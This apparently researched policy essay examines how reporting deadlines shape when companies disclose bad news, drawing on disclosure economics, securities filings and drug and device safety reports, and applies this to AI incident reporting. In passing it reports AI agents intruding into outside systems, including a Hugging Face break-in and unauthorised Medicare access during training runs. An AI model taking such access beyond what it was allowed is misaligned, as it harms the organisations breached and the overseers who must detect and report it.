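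*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gave two theories of why managers withhold information. Later researchers built mainly on the one in which investors don't know whether the manager has learned anything. Suppose a company could be worth anything from zero to $100 million, with every value equally likely, and investors think there is a 50% chance that its manager knows the figure. In equilibrium, investors value a silent company at about $41 million. A manager who knows that the true figure is $60 million discloses it. One who knows that it is $20 million keeps quiet, because investors can't distinguish that manager from one who knows nothing. If investors think it 90% likely that the manager knows, the value of a silent company falls to about $24 million.

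An authority that hears nothing from a developer has the same difficulty. It can't tell whether no incident occurred, the developer hasn't noticed one, or the developer knows of one and is waiting to report it. The monitoring duty that OpenAI urged California to adopt would make ignorance a less believable excuse, so it could shorten the reporting lag as well as the detection lag.

Bad news from one company can also change whether another gains by staying silent. In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer model managers who expect public news about market conditions. For example, a manager who knows the company is worth $35 million might keep quiet while investors value it at $41 million. If bad news about the industry cuts that valuation to $30 million, the manager gains by disclosing. Many firms may do this at once, so bad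 news arrives in clusters. Good public news makes firms more willing to stay silent. Before the public news arrives, even firms with fairly good news may hold it back, because they can't withdraw a disclosure and might do better by waiting.

*Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a manager who may learn two pieces of information over two periods, and finds that investors interpret later disclosures more favourably. The paper's 2011 draft explains why, using the case where the manager reveals only one piece. If the manager revealed it early and then fell silent, investors increasingly suspect that the second piece is bad. If the manager revealed it late, investors can rule out some of the cases in which the manager knew a mediocre second piece from the start, because the manager would have disclosed that piece earlier. Investors then think it more likely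 that the manager doesn't know the second piece, so the company's share price is higher.

This result applies only partly to incident reports. It assumes that outsiders don't know when the company learned each fact, but an authority that can date the discovery will hold a late report against the company. Still, the result suggests that staged reporting has a disadvantage for the company, which looks worse with each week that passes without an update after a short first notice. A company that foresees this may prefer to send one complete report later.

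The value of silence also depends on what outsiders expect. If they believe that developers report within three days, a quiet week makes a developer look safe, and a developer with something to hide gains more by staying quiet. In Marinovic and Varas's main model, this incentive keeps firms from disclosing all bad news promptly, so they disclose it only some of the time. In a version of the model with a whistleblower who investigates for a reward, some concealment remains no matter how large the penalty, because the whistleblower would have no reason to investigate if firms never hid anything.

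In all of these models, managers care about a share price. A confidential report to an authority doesn't move a share price unless it leaks, so the models are more useful for explaining when a developer tells the public than when it tells the government.

### When reporting oneself pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled when people who have caused harm will report it to the authority. In the model, they report if the penalty for reporting is no more than the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the authority catches half of those who stay silent and fines them $1 million, a company will report only if the penalty for reporting is $500,000 or less.

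For an AI developer, most of the harm from reporting comes from lawsuits and bad publicity, which a state's safe harbour can't remove. The less likely a company is to be caught, the larger the reduction in penalty has to be to make reporting worthwhile. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that people who confess should receive a larger reduction when the police have less evidence against them. A safe harbour built on this principle would offer the largest reduction on the first day and a smaller one as investigators gathered evidence. It would also need inspections, because a company with no chance of getting caught has no reason to accept even a small penalty.

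The threat of discovery can lead people to report their own violations, which saves the authority the money it would spend investigating them. Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why some people still stay silent. The reduction in penalty for reporting may be too small, people may underestimate the risk or not realise that they have broken a rule, and some know that the authority is unlikely to catch them in particular. The second reason fits the AI laws well, because a developer could honestly conclude that an incident falls outside the definition.

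Their model doesn't include time, so it predicts whether someone reports but not when. In *Delays in Leniency Application*, Gärtner and Zhou (2012) studied when members of European price-fixing cartels confessed to seek lighter fines. Using 16 years of European Commission decisions, they found that members often applied for leniency long after the cartel had collapsed. A promise of leniency alone doesn't seem to produce quick reports.

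### Innocent reasons for a spike

A company can file on the last day without having waited for its own benefit. Suppose the deadline is day 15 and investigations take from one to 30 days, with every length equally likely. An honest developer files when it has finished, or on day 15 with whatever it has. Sixteen of every 30 reports then arrive on day 15. If some honest developers insist on finishing first, some reports will also arrive after the deadline.

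Staff also work to deadlines. A lawyer with ten tasks will often do the most urgent one first and leave a report that is due in 12 days. The authority then gets the report late in the window, although the company gains nothing from this kind of delay and may not have decided on it.

### How to estimate bunching

Economists measure such spikes with a method they first developed for taxes, where many people report incomes right where a tax rate changes. Kleven's *Bunching* (2016) distinguishes kinks, where the slope of the incentive changes, from notches, where its level jumps. A fine that grows with each late day creates a kink at the deadline, and a one-off fine creates a notch.

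A World Bank guide explains how to measure bunching. The researcher chooses the range of days around the deadline where filings seem unusually common, then fits a smooth curve to the filings outside that range. Extending the curve across the range gives an estimate of how many filings would have arrived there without the deadline, and the bunching is the actual number minus that estimate.

Suppose an authority receives about 20 reports on each of days 1 to 12, then 25 on day 13, 35 on day 14 and 90 on day 15. The curve predicts 20 a day, or 60 over the last three days. The authority actually receives 150, an excess of 90 reports, or four and a half days' worth of ordinary filings. If the fine is one-off, the researcher should also leave out the days just after the deadline, when filings may be unusually rare.

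The answer depends on the curve, and no data can show directly what would have happened without a deadline. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show how many of the 90 reports came from companies that were ready on, say, day 5 and waited, and how many came from companies that needed 25 days and hurried. The deadline delayed the first group's reports and sped up the second group's, but both add to the same spike. Later sections cover measured spikes in securities filings and late tails in drug and device reports. AI developers have so far filed too few reports for the method to work.

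### Telling strategic delay from slow work

Since a spike fits every explanation, researchers need other evidence.

| Observation | Strategic delay | Slow investigation | Staff working to deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike on the last permitted day | Expected | Expected if companies file unfinished reports | Expected |
| Worse news comes later | Expected if silence is worth more when the news is worse | Expected if worse incidents are harder to investigate | Not expected |
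| Filings move when the deadline moves | Expected | Expected, but earlier reports would be less complete | Expected |
| Bad news comes out when few people will notice | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |

Comparing how quickly companies report good and bad news works best when both take equally long to establish. A quarterly loss takes about as long to calculate as a quarterly profit, so announcing losses later is suspicious. AI incidents don't allow this comparison, because an agent that breaks into three companies is worse news than an agent that breaks into one and also takes more work to investigate.

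A change in the deadline shows whether companies needed the time. If the spike in reports moves from day 15 to day 3 and the reports are just as complete, the other 12 days were unnecessary, though that doesn't show why companies used them. New York and Illinois will soon provide a small test. Once their 72-hour rules take effect in January 2027, a developer will have little reason to take the full 15 days to report to California. California's officials could then compare the reports they received in 2026 with later ones, but the definition is so narrow that they may have hardly any to compare.

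Announcing a problem on a busy news day is more revealing, because delays caused by slow investigations or busy lawyers should not end more often on days when the public is distracted. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Jens Foerderer and Sebastian Schuetz looked for this pattern in American data-breach announcements from 2008 to 2018, using *The Wall Street Journal* to measure how busy the business press was each day. Share prices fell after announcements on average, but they fell less on heavy news days, according to the Technical University of Munich (2022). Companies appeared to use the tactic most often for severe breaches and those involving health data, financial data or credentials, according to INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers*. Foerderer recommended cutting the disclosure deadline from 30 days to three, which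 would leave companies far fewer days to choose from.

This test works only for public announcements, because a confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services gets no more attention on a quiet news day than on a busy one.

### Hiding among other companies' recalls

A company can also release bad news just after a competitor does. Ujjal Mukherjee, Kaitlin Wowak and colleagues studied this in *Hiding in the Herd*, using 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013. They separated recalls that started a cluster from those that followed by fitting a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another.

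They found that 73% of recalls came in clusters. A cluster typically formed after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first. The share-price penalty for the leading recall was up to 67% larger than for the followers. Followers benefited most if they came soon after the leader, and a leader's penalty grew with the time since the last cluster. A carmaker with a defect to announce therefore had a reason to wait until another carmaker had announced a recall.

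The 73% is less dramatic than it sounds because, by these averages, the clusters (about 265 of them) together covered roughly half of the 48 years. Recalls were then about two and a half times as frequent inside clusters as outside them. That is still a clear pattern, although the calculation is rough because the number of recalls per year varied.

The financial motive doesn't prove that carmakers acted on it. Recalls may cluster because several carmakers bought the same faulty part, or because one company's recall prompted others to check their own cars. Acharya's theory also produces clusters, because a competitor's bad news lowers the value of silence. Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, writes that firms time their recalls this way "whether consciously or unconsciously". The timing of AI developers' disclosures is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic disclosed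 intrusions by its agents in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. That case may have prompted the search that found them, OpenAI's disclosure may have made it easier for Anthropic to speak, or both.

The American car safety regulator doesn't require companies to say when they first knew of a defect. Wowak proposed that it should, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for drugs and medical devices. Roddel reports that the FDA can use those dates to measure how long each company took. Companies supply the dates themselves, so a dishonest one could still give a later date, but it would have to lie in writing. California's form for AI incidents asks when the incident happened but not when the developer discovered it.

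## Do filers wait for the deadline? Evidence from securities law

American securities law requires investors and companies to report many events that outsiders can date for themselves. A quarter ends on the same day for everyone, and brokers and exchanges record every trade, so researchers can measure how much of a reporting window filers use. Nobody can yet do this for AI incidents reported to California, because the state's form doesn't ask for the discovery date.

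Investors file the reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which makes them public. Filing early reveals information to rivals and other traders, so investors usually benefit from waiting.

### Quarterly holdings reports

An investment manager with at least $100 million in US-listed shares must report what it held at the end of each quarter on Form 13F within 45 days. The manager can take this list from its own records. In 2013 an association of corporate secretaries told the SEC that two days would be enough. Fund managers replied that they needed time to check the figures and that faster reports would help other traders exploit them.

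Christoffersen, Danesh and Musto (2018), in *Why Do Institutions Delay Reporting Their Shareholdings?*, collected the filing dates of almost 117,000 of these reports from 1999 to 2012. The average manager took 37 days. Half of the reports had arrived by day 43 and 83% by day 45, so about a third came in on days 44 and 45, roughly 14 times the average daily rate over the first 43 days. Most of the remaining 17% were probably on time too, since a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day. More than 99% had arrived by day 50.

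Managers had filed 47% of reports by day 43 in the period up to 2006, but only 42% after that. This slowdown is evidence against the possibility that an accurate report takes about 45 days to prepare, because better software should have shortened the lag over the years.

Hedge funds, which trade more actively than most institutions and have more reason to conceal their holdings, also filed later. By day 40 they had filed 24% of their reports, compared with 50% for other institutions. They filed 30% on day 45 alone, compared with 16% for the others. The share of hedge fund reports that took 45 days or more rose from about 30% in the early years to about 60% by the end of the period, while the share for other institutions stayed near 25%. The time needed to list their holdings probably doesn't explain this increase.

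Christoffersen and colleagues tested three reasons managers might wait to file. The first is copycats, who imitate a manager's portfolio without paying for the research. Copying does the most harm to managers who plan to keep buying the same shares, but these managers didn't file later than others. The second is front-running, in which other traders guess what a manager will do next and trade first. Managers did file later after clients added or withdrew large sums, which forces managers to trade. The effect was stronger for withdrawals, when trades are easier to predict because a manager can sell only what it already owns. The third is hiding votes. Hedge funds and active managers filed slightly later after buying more of a company's shares around the date that determines who may vote at its meeting.

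These motives are real, but they explain little of the spike. The front-running effect appears only among passive institutions, which are not the ones that wait longest, and the voting effect is small. A manager's previous timing is a much better predictor. Managers that had taken 45 days or more in the previous quarter were about 41 percentage points more likely to do so again. Many hedge funds may simply have a standing policy of filing on the last day, because an early report gains them nothing and might occasionally hurt them. For the less secretive institutions, some of the spike probably comes from staff working to a deadline.

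Only about 2% of reports arrived well past the deadline, after day 49, even though the SEC rarely punished anyone. Christoffersen and colleagues found one notable case, a firm called Quattro Global Capital, which paid a $100,000 fine after filing no reports between 2002 and 2005.

### Ten days to reveal a stake

An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company and may want to influence it must file a Schedule 13D. The investor had ten days to file until the SEC shortened the window. The disclosure matters most for activist hedge funds, which buy a stake and then press the company to change its strategy or its board. The share price tends to rise once an activist's stake becomes public, so a fund has an incentive to finish buying before it files.

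In *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors*, Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues (2013) studied about 2,000 filings by activist hedge funds from 1994 to 2007 and could date both steps for 1,870 of them.

| Business days from crossing 5% to filing | Filings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 310 | 16.5% |
| 4–7 | 518 | 27.6% |
| 8–10 | 849 | 45.3% |
| 11–15 | 61 | 3.3% |
| More than 15 | 132 | 7.1% |

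Nearly 20% of the funds filed on the tenth day. These filings were less concentrated at the deadline than 13F holdings reports, and 44% of the funds filed within seven business days. Waiting until day ten is riskier for a fund than waiting to file a 13F, because other traders may notice the buying.

More than 10% of the filings were late even when the ten days were counted as business days. The SEC counts calendar days, and by that measure more than 20% were late. Bebchuk and colleagues used the more lenient count because they suspected that some funds were counting business days. If professional investors with lawyers can disagree about what "ten days" means, there will be much more room to disagree about a word like "discovering" in an AI law.

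Funds that took longer to file did not report bigger stakes. The median reported stake was 7.4% for funds that filed within a day of crossing 5% and 6.2% for those that took eight to ten days. Trading volume was about 400% above normal on the day a fund crossed the threshold and much closer to normal afterwards, which suggests that most of the buying was over by the end of that day.

The funds took longer to file when the target was a large company and when its share price rose more around the disclosure. The second pattern fits strategic delay, since a fund gains more from secrecy when the news will move the price further. Some funds may also have used the time to tip off allies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (2020) describes research on campaigns in which someone outside the fund appeared to know about the filing in advance. In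 those cases, extra trading in the ten days before the filing came to about 0.5% of the company's shares. The shares also did better than usual in the ten days after the filing, which made advance knowledge valuable.

Bebchuk and colleagues wrote their article to oppose a law firm's petition for a one-day window, and two of their arguments are in tension. They say a shorter window would hardly reduce the stakes that activist funds build before disclosure, because the funds buy so much on the first day. They also say it would cut the funds' profits enough to discourage them from investing, which would hurt other shareholders. Both could be true if a small loss of profit deters many funds, but Bebchuk and colleagues don't show that it does.

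Activists made less than a tenth of all Schedule 13D filings from 1994 to 2007. In a sample from June 2011, Bebchuk and colleagues found that the median filing time was ten days for both activist funds and other filers, and that at least a quarter of the non-activists took 13 days or more. Many of the non-activists were planning to take control of the company or had received their shares in a private deal, so they had less to gain from buying secretly on the open market, but they still used the whole filing window.

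### What four business days are worth

A listed company must report significant events, such as a major contract, on Form 8-K within four business days. Its executives and directors often know the news before the company files, and some of them trade its shares during that time.

In *The 8-K Trading Gap*, Cohen, Jackson and Mitts (2015) gathered 15,419 8-K filings for which insiders had traded between the event and the filing. These trades beat the market by 0.42% on average. Insiders seldom bought shares on the open market in this period, but when they did, they beat it by 1.63%. The researchers also examined new agreements with business partners, whether or not insiders had traded. Buying the company's shares on the day of the agreement and selling just before the announcement would have beaten the market by 0.354% on average, so some of the news had evidently affected the share price before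 the company published it.

These returns are large for a few days, but they come from a selected group. The researchers started with more than 160,000 filings over ten years (Beaumont 2015, *8-K Gap*), so fewer than one in ten had the kind of insider trade they were looking for. According to Columbia Law School's *Public Company Insiders Regularly Profit by Trading on Information*, the researchers did not test whether the trades were illegal. They also did not show that any company filed later so that its insiders could trade first.

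The study is therefore evidence about the value of a delay, not about who chooses it. It also suggests that people inside a company may gain from a delay when the company does not. An AI developer's staff could be in that position if they were about to sell shares to private investors.

Members of Congress have tried to restrict what insiders may do during the four days before a filing is due, without changing the deadline. Mondaq's *Bills introduced to address 8-K trading gap* reports that an earlier bill died in the Senate and that Representative Maloney and Senator Chris Van Hollen introduced a similar one in 2021. An equivalent rule for AI would keep the 15-day deadline but forbid a developer from, for example, releasing the model concerned until it had filed its report. That would remove one reason to wait, but it would not help with incidents involving models already on sale.

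### When the windows got shorter

The United States has shortened all but one of these windows since 2002. The exception is the 45 days for quarterly holdings.

| Report | Old window | New window | Year of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders' trades in their own company (Form 4) | Until the tenth day of the following month | Two business days | 2002 |
| Significant company events (Form 8-K) | 5 business days or 15 calendar days, depending on the event | Four business days | 2004 |
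| Stakes above 5% (Schedule 13D) | Ten calendar days | Five business days | 2024 |

None of the studies described so far measures filing dates both before and after a deadline cut. Christoffersen and colleagues studied a filing window that did not change, Bebchuk and colleagues' data end in 2007, and Cohen and colleagues' sample begins only in 2004. But some of what happened can be inferred from the size of the cuts.

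The deadline for reporting insider trades changed so much that any insider who obeyed the new rule had to report sooner. Before the change, an executive who sold shares on 3 June could report the sale as late as 10 July, 37 days later. Under the two-day rule, the report is due on about 5 June. Even for a sale at the end of the month, the deadline became roughly a week earlier. Whether insiders now report on the first day or the second makes little difference to other investors.

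The new Schedule 13D deadline of five business days is normally seven calendar days, only three fewer than before. The count starts on the first business day after the purchase, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC Adopts Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. A fund that crosses 5% on a Monday must now file by the following Monday. It previously had until the Thursday after that.

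Of the 1,870 old filings that Bebchuk and colleagues could date, 1,042 took more than seven business days and would have been late under the new rule. That is 56%, and it is a minimum because any filed on the sixth or seventh business day would have been late too. If all those funds had instead filed on the last day the new rule allowed, more than half of all filings would have arrived on that day, compared with nearly 20% under the old rule. A shorter deadline can therefore make filings earlier and also concentrate more of them on the last day.

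This calculation assumes that the funds behaved in 2024 as they had in 2007, but the population of filers has changed. According to the SEC's account of its decision in the Federal Register (2023), investors filed about 2,800 initial Schedule 13Ds a year from 1997 to 2010 but only about 1,400 a year from 2011 to 2022. The 994 lead filers in 2022 included just 22 that SEC staff classed as prominent activists. Staff also corrected the count of initial filings in 2020 from 2,288, the figure the SEC used when it proposed the rule, to 1,148, because the original data contained duplicates.

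The SEC justified the cut partly by saying that software and electronic filing had made reports quicker to prepare. Some investors objected that parts of the work were no faster than before. The agency did not find that activists were building larger secret stakes than in the past, which had been the petitioners' main complaint. It could still argue that the public should get the same information three days sooner, and I found no sign in the earlier timing data that most filers needed the extra time.

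A rule that sets no number of days seems to work worse than one that allows a long window. Until October 2004, German law required company insiders to report their trades "without delay". In *Sooner or Later*, Betzer and Theissen (2008) found that substantial delays were common, and longer in companies with widely dispersed shareholders. Share prices reacted just as strongly to late reports, so investors had not already worked out the news by other means. They conclude that prices were distorted until the report appeared. The EU AI Act uses a similar phrase, "without undue delay".

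American investors handled a vague deadline better. Schedule 13D filers had to report material changes "promptly", and some told the SEC that the industry took this to mean within two business days. The SEC had said publicly that a filer might reasonably need only one day, which may have helped create that norm. The new rule set the deadline at two business days.

### Friday evenings and busy days

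A company that can't delay bad news for long may still choose what time of day to release it. In a 2015 study of quarterly earnings announcements, Ed deHaan, Terry Shevlin and Jacob Thornock found that companies tended to release bad news after trading hours and on days when many others were reporting, and that investors paid less attention at those times. In 2016, Benjamin Segal and Dan Segal reached a similar conclusion about non-earnings bad news that companies reported on Form 8-K.

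The claim that companies save bad news for Friday evenings is more doubtful. DeHaan and colleagues did not find that investors paid less attention on Fridays. In 2009, Jeffrey Doyle and Matthew Magilke studied companies that changed the timing of their earnings announcements and found no sign that they were moving bad news to Fridays or to the hours after the market closed. Companies may announce after hours simply to give everyone time to read the news before trading resumes.

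Under the 2023 rule, a Schedule 13D filing counts for the same day if it arrives by 10 p.m., rather than the earlier cutoff of 5.30 p.m., according to JD Supra. A fund can therefore meet its deadline by disclosing several hours after the market closes on the last permitted day.

How soon an official reads a confidential AI incident report matters, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia showed, but public attention does not. If a developer files at 9 p.m. on a Friday and the authority has nobody on duty, the report meets a 72-hour deadline but may sit unread until Monday.

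### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The 13F study covers filers who have all the facts on the first day, gain a little from secrecy and can't change when the filing window opens. An AI developer that has just had an incident has few of the facts and would spend some of its 15 days on real work, so the securities evidence can't show how much of its lag would be strategic. The evidence does suggest that a developer may not file as soon as its report is ready.

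Developers and hedge funds also have different reasons to wait, because a hedge fund's filing is public and a developer's report to California is confidential. Developers should therefore be more willing than hedge funds to file early, unless they want to postpone an investigation.

The most important difference is the starting date. A fund that crossed 5% on a Monday can't credibly claim to have crossed on Thursday, because its broker has the records. A developer may be able to date its discovery to the day it decided that the event was reportable. If many developers did this and then filed quickly, their reports would show no spike at the deadline, however long they had waited. The lack of a spike would therefore be much weaker evidence of promptness for AI developers than for investors.

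AI developers are also too few for averages to be very informative. One hedge fund that usually files on day 45 hardly affects a sample of 117,000 reports, but one large AI company that usually files at its deadline could account for most of a state's filings.

### AI incidents in companies' securities filings

Two studies from late 2026 examined whether listed companies ever mention AI incidents to investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) used the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, to match 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's 8-Ks and its quarterly and annual reports for the following 12 months.

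In their filings, companies described only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) specifically enough to identify. For three more, they mentioned a resulting lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. For 278 others, they used only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for the remaining 22 the researchers found nothing related.

The incidents that did appear had mostly cost money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring item connected with Cruise, its self-driving car subsidiary. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors got a specific mention or a related legal disclosure.

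Chincholikar and Chawla also varied the length of the search, which helps distinguish late disclosure from no disclosure. Companies had disclosed about three of the incidents or their legal consequences within six months, and seven within 12 months. Extending the search to 18 and then 24 months added none. Some recent incidents had not yet had 24 months of filings, but the result was much the same for those with a complete 12-month record. Most of the incidents seem never to have appeared in filings, since more should have turned up later if companies had merely been slow.

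The companies may still have complied with the law. They have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and many of these incidents were small relative to the revenue of Alphabet or Meta, which together account for 167 of the 307. The study did not cover earnings calls, press releases or company websites, so investors may have learned of some incidents there. The database also includes only incidents that attracted attention. The press had already reported them, so companies could hide little by leaving them out of their filings, and the study can't show how companies treat incidents that nobody else knows about.

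Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used a larger set of 1,901 incidents and asked an easier question: whether the company had ever disclosed that *type* of risk. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed it before the incident and did not do so in its next regular filing. Companies added the risk afterwards in only 5% of cases, and they themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

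Disclosure depended heavily on who was harmed. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. For example, after Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, Alphabet's filings contained a general warning about that kind of harm, but they contained no warning that matched a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents and filings, but human coders agreed closely with the models on the samples they checked.

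Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that the SEC define material AI incidents, drawing on its rule for cyberattacks. Their examples include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require a company to compensate or assist many customers. Such a definition would probably bring more incidents into filings, but it would still leave out an agent's intrusion into a government website if the company could reasonably say that investors wouldn't care.

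## Do deadlines hold without enforcement? Evidence from drug and device safety

Almost all investment managers file their quarterly holdings within a few days of the deadline, although the SEC rarely punishes lateness. But these reports only list shares that the managers already know they own. Drug and device makers have a harder task because they must report malfunctions, as well as deaths and injuries that their own products may have caused, and they often hear of these from a doctor or patient who leaves out important details. The FDA has also seldom punished late reports, so these companies' record is a better guide to how AI developers might treat a deadline that nobody enforces.

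### The American rules

eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a drug maker to report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first learning of it. A serious reaction is one that kills the patient, endangers their life, puts them in hospital, disables them or causes a birth defect. An unexpected reaction is one that isn't on the drug's label. The company generally doesn't have to decide whether the drug caused the reaction. It must investigate promptly and report any new information within 15 days of receiving it. If it can't find out more, it should keep a record of its attempts. A report doesn't count as an admission that the drug did harm.

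Under *21 CFR Part 803*, device makers have 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction. The deadline is five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for such reports in writing. The 30 days start when any employee becomes aware of the event. In urgent cases, the regulation counts the company as aware once a relevant manager, or anyone whose job includes safety reporting, learns of the danger "from any information, including any trend analysis". A company therefore can't postpone its deadline by leaving the decision to its lawyers, as an AI developer might under California's "discovering" trigger.

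Thirty days is long by international standards. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five authorities, lists the European Union's limits for device incidents as two days for a serious public health threat, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act uses the same three numbers. Canada allows ten days for deaths, Japan generally allows 15, and China requires notice within 24 hours.

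### How late the device reports were

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Dhruva, Everhart and colleagues, 2025) examines 4,432,548 first reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. It counts the days from the date each manufacturer said it had learned of the event to the date the FDA received the report.

| Time taken | Reports | Share |
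|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that figure includes undated reports. About 600,000 reports, or 13.5% of the total, were demonstrably late. If every undated report was also late, the share was 29%. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late.

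Most manufacturers' reports therefore met a deadline that the FDA seldom enforced, but two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. Weak penalties could cause such long delays, as could companies finding old incidents in their files.

*Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database* (2025), which covers the FDA's device database from 1991 to 2022, found that manufacturers took 80 days on average to report a death and 89 days to report a malfunction. Distributors took 40 and 44 days. These averages can be misleading about the typical report, because most reports could have been prompt even with an average of 80 days. For example, if 85% of reports arrived after 20 days and the other 15% after 420, the average would be 80 days.

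None of these figures shows whether companies wait until day 30. The main categories in Dhruva and colleagues' study group reports from day 2 with reports from day 30, so they would hide even a large spike at the deadline. Anyone can test this, because the study's lead author posted the files needed to rebuild its figures in Everhart (2025), *Data and Code for "Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers"*.

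### Three companies and their backlogs

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers produced 54.8% of the late reports. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, gives their shares as 25.2% for Becton Dickinson, 19.5% for Medtronic and 10.1% for Dentsply. Thirteen devices, including infusion pumps and glucose monitors, accounted for 50.4%, according to Medical Device Network. (The study's abstract runs the two figures together and gives 54.8% for both.)

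Medical Device Network also reports that the average manufacturer was late with 23.4% of its reports, which is worse than the overall rate. Some of these companies may have filed only one or two reports, and one late report out of one counts as 100%. Still, the average suggests that lateness was also common among small manufacturers, and that the big three stand out partly because they file so many reports.

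Everhart told AHCJ that a large proportion of late reports often arrived in a single month, which suggested to him that manufacturers "might be sitting on this information, maybe not in a nefarious way" (*Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says*, 2025). One glucose monitor accounted for roughly 42,000 late reports, 7% of the total. Its on-time reports arrived steadily throughout the study period, but all its late reports arrived in the month when the company recalled the device.

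A data analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green found that device reports tend to follow recalls more than they precede them. That could happen without manufacturers delaying reports, because news of a recall prompts customers to complain. But slow customer complaints can't explain the late reports about the glucose monitor. The manufacturer's own dates show that the company had the information more than 30 days before the FDA received it.

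Becton Dickinson's explanation resembles what happened at OpenAI. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the reports came from a review of 2 million service records dating back to 2018, which the company did after an inspection in March 2020. By that account, they were not complaints that the company had received and held back. If the review produced all of its late reports, the company found about 150,000 reportable events in its own files, or about one for every 13 records.

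By this account, Becton Dickinson had a detection problem. But its reports were late by its own notification dates, probably because somebody who serviced the pumps had recorded the faults at the time. Under a rule that counts any employee's knowledge, a company fails to report a fault if a technician writes it down and nobody reads the record. OpenAI's review of old training runs differs in that apparently no employee had noticed the Medicare access until August. If an engineer had seen it in June and logged it as routine, the reporting period might have started then under a rule like the FDA's.

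Becton Dickinson's search made its record look worse, and OpenAI's search for past incidents did the same to OpenAI's record. A regulator that fined companies for each late report, regardless of how the lateness was discovered, would discourage them from searching.

### Drug reactions and deaths

*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined 1.6 million reports that drug makers sent to the FDA from January 2004 to June 2014. Companies missed the 15-day deadline in 9.9% of cases. According to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* (2015), 5.2% took 16 to 90 days, 2.2% took 91 to 180 days and 2.5% took longer.

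Drug makers thus had half as much time to report as device makers and a better compliance record. The industries and years differ, so the comparison can't show that short deadlines improve compliance. But it is evidence against the idea that companies report late mainly because they have too little time.

Companies were more often late in reporting deaths than other events. They met the deadline for 88.3% of reports involving a death and 90.7% of the others, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. (Psychiatric News puts the late share for deaths slightly higher, at 13%.) Reports involving a death were still more often late after Ma and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other drugs the patient was taking, who had told the company about the event, and whether the report was electronic or on paper (MDedge,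 *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*).

This is the study's most quoted finding, but the gap is small. Companies sent 40,464 late reports involving a death. If they had reported deaths as punctually as other outcomes, that number would have been about 32,000. Even if the whole difference were strategic, it would explain only about 8,000 of the 160,383 late reports.

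Device makers show no such pattern. By BMJ Group's counts, late reports made up 7.4% of all reports of deaths, 12.8% of reports of injuries and 14.0% of reports of malfunctions. These totals include undated reports, which may not be spread evenly across the three categories. Manufacturers also often record deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive, so some of the most embarrassing cases may be in the wrong category. The share of dated reports that were late did rise with the riskiness of the device, from 6.9% in the FDA's lowest risk class to 22.4% in the highest. But a few companies sent so many of the late reports that one or two product lines could account for much of that difference.

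### The innocent explanations

Deaths take longer to investigate than minor reactions such as rashes. The drug companies' trade group told the Star Tribune that its members typically check reports from patients and doctors and often ask them for more information. Susan Alpert, a consultant who had worked at the FDA and in industry, gave the fullest defence in the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Deadly Delays* (2016). She accepted that a very small number of companies may delay on purpose, but said that most reports are late because the details the FDA requires are hard to get. Obtaining autopsy notes and hospital records and protecting patients' privacy can delay a report.

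The regulation gives this defence some support. It lists 34 items for each report, including the patient's weight and the drug's lot number, and a careful employee may not want to send a form with half of them blank. But it also provides for follow-up reports, so the company can send what it has and add the autopsy results later. Karaca-Mandic made this point to Schmidt in *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events*. Waiting for an autopsy also does not easily explain the 2.5% of reports that took more than six months. *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) reports that Marinovic and his co-authors saw no plausible practical reason for delays of that length.

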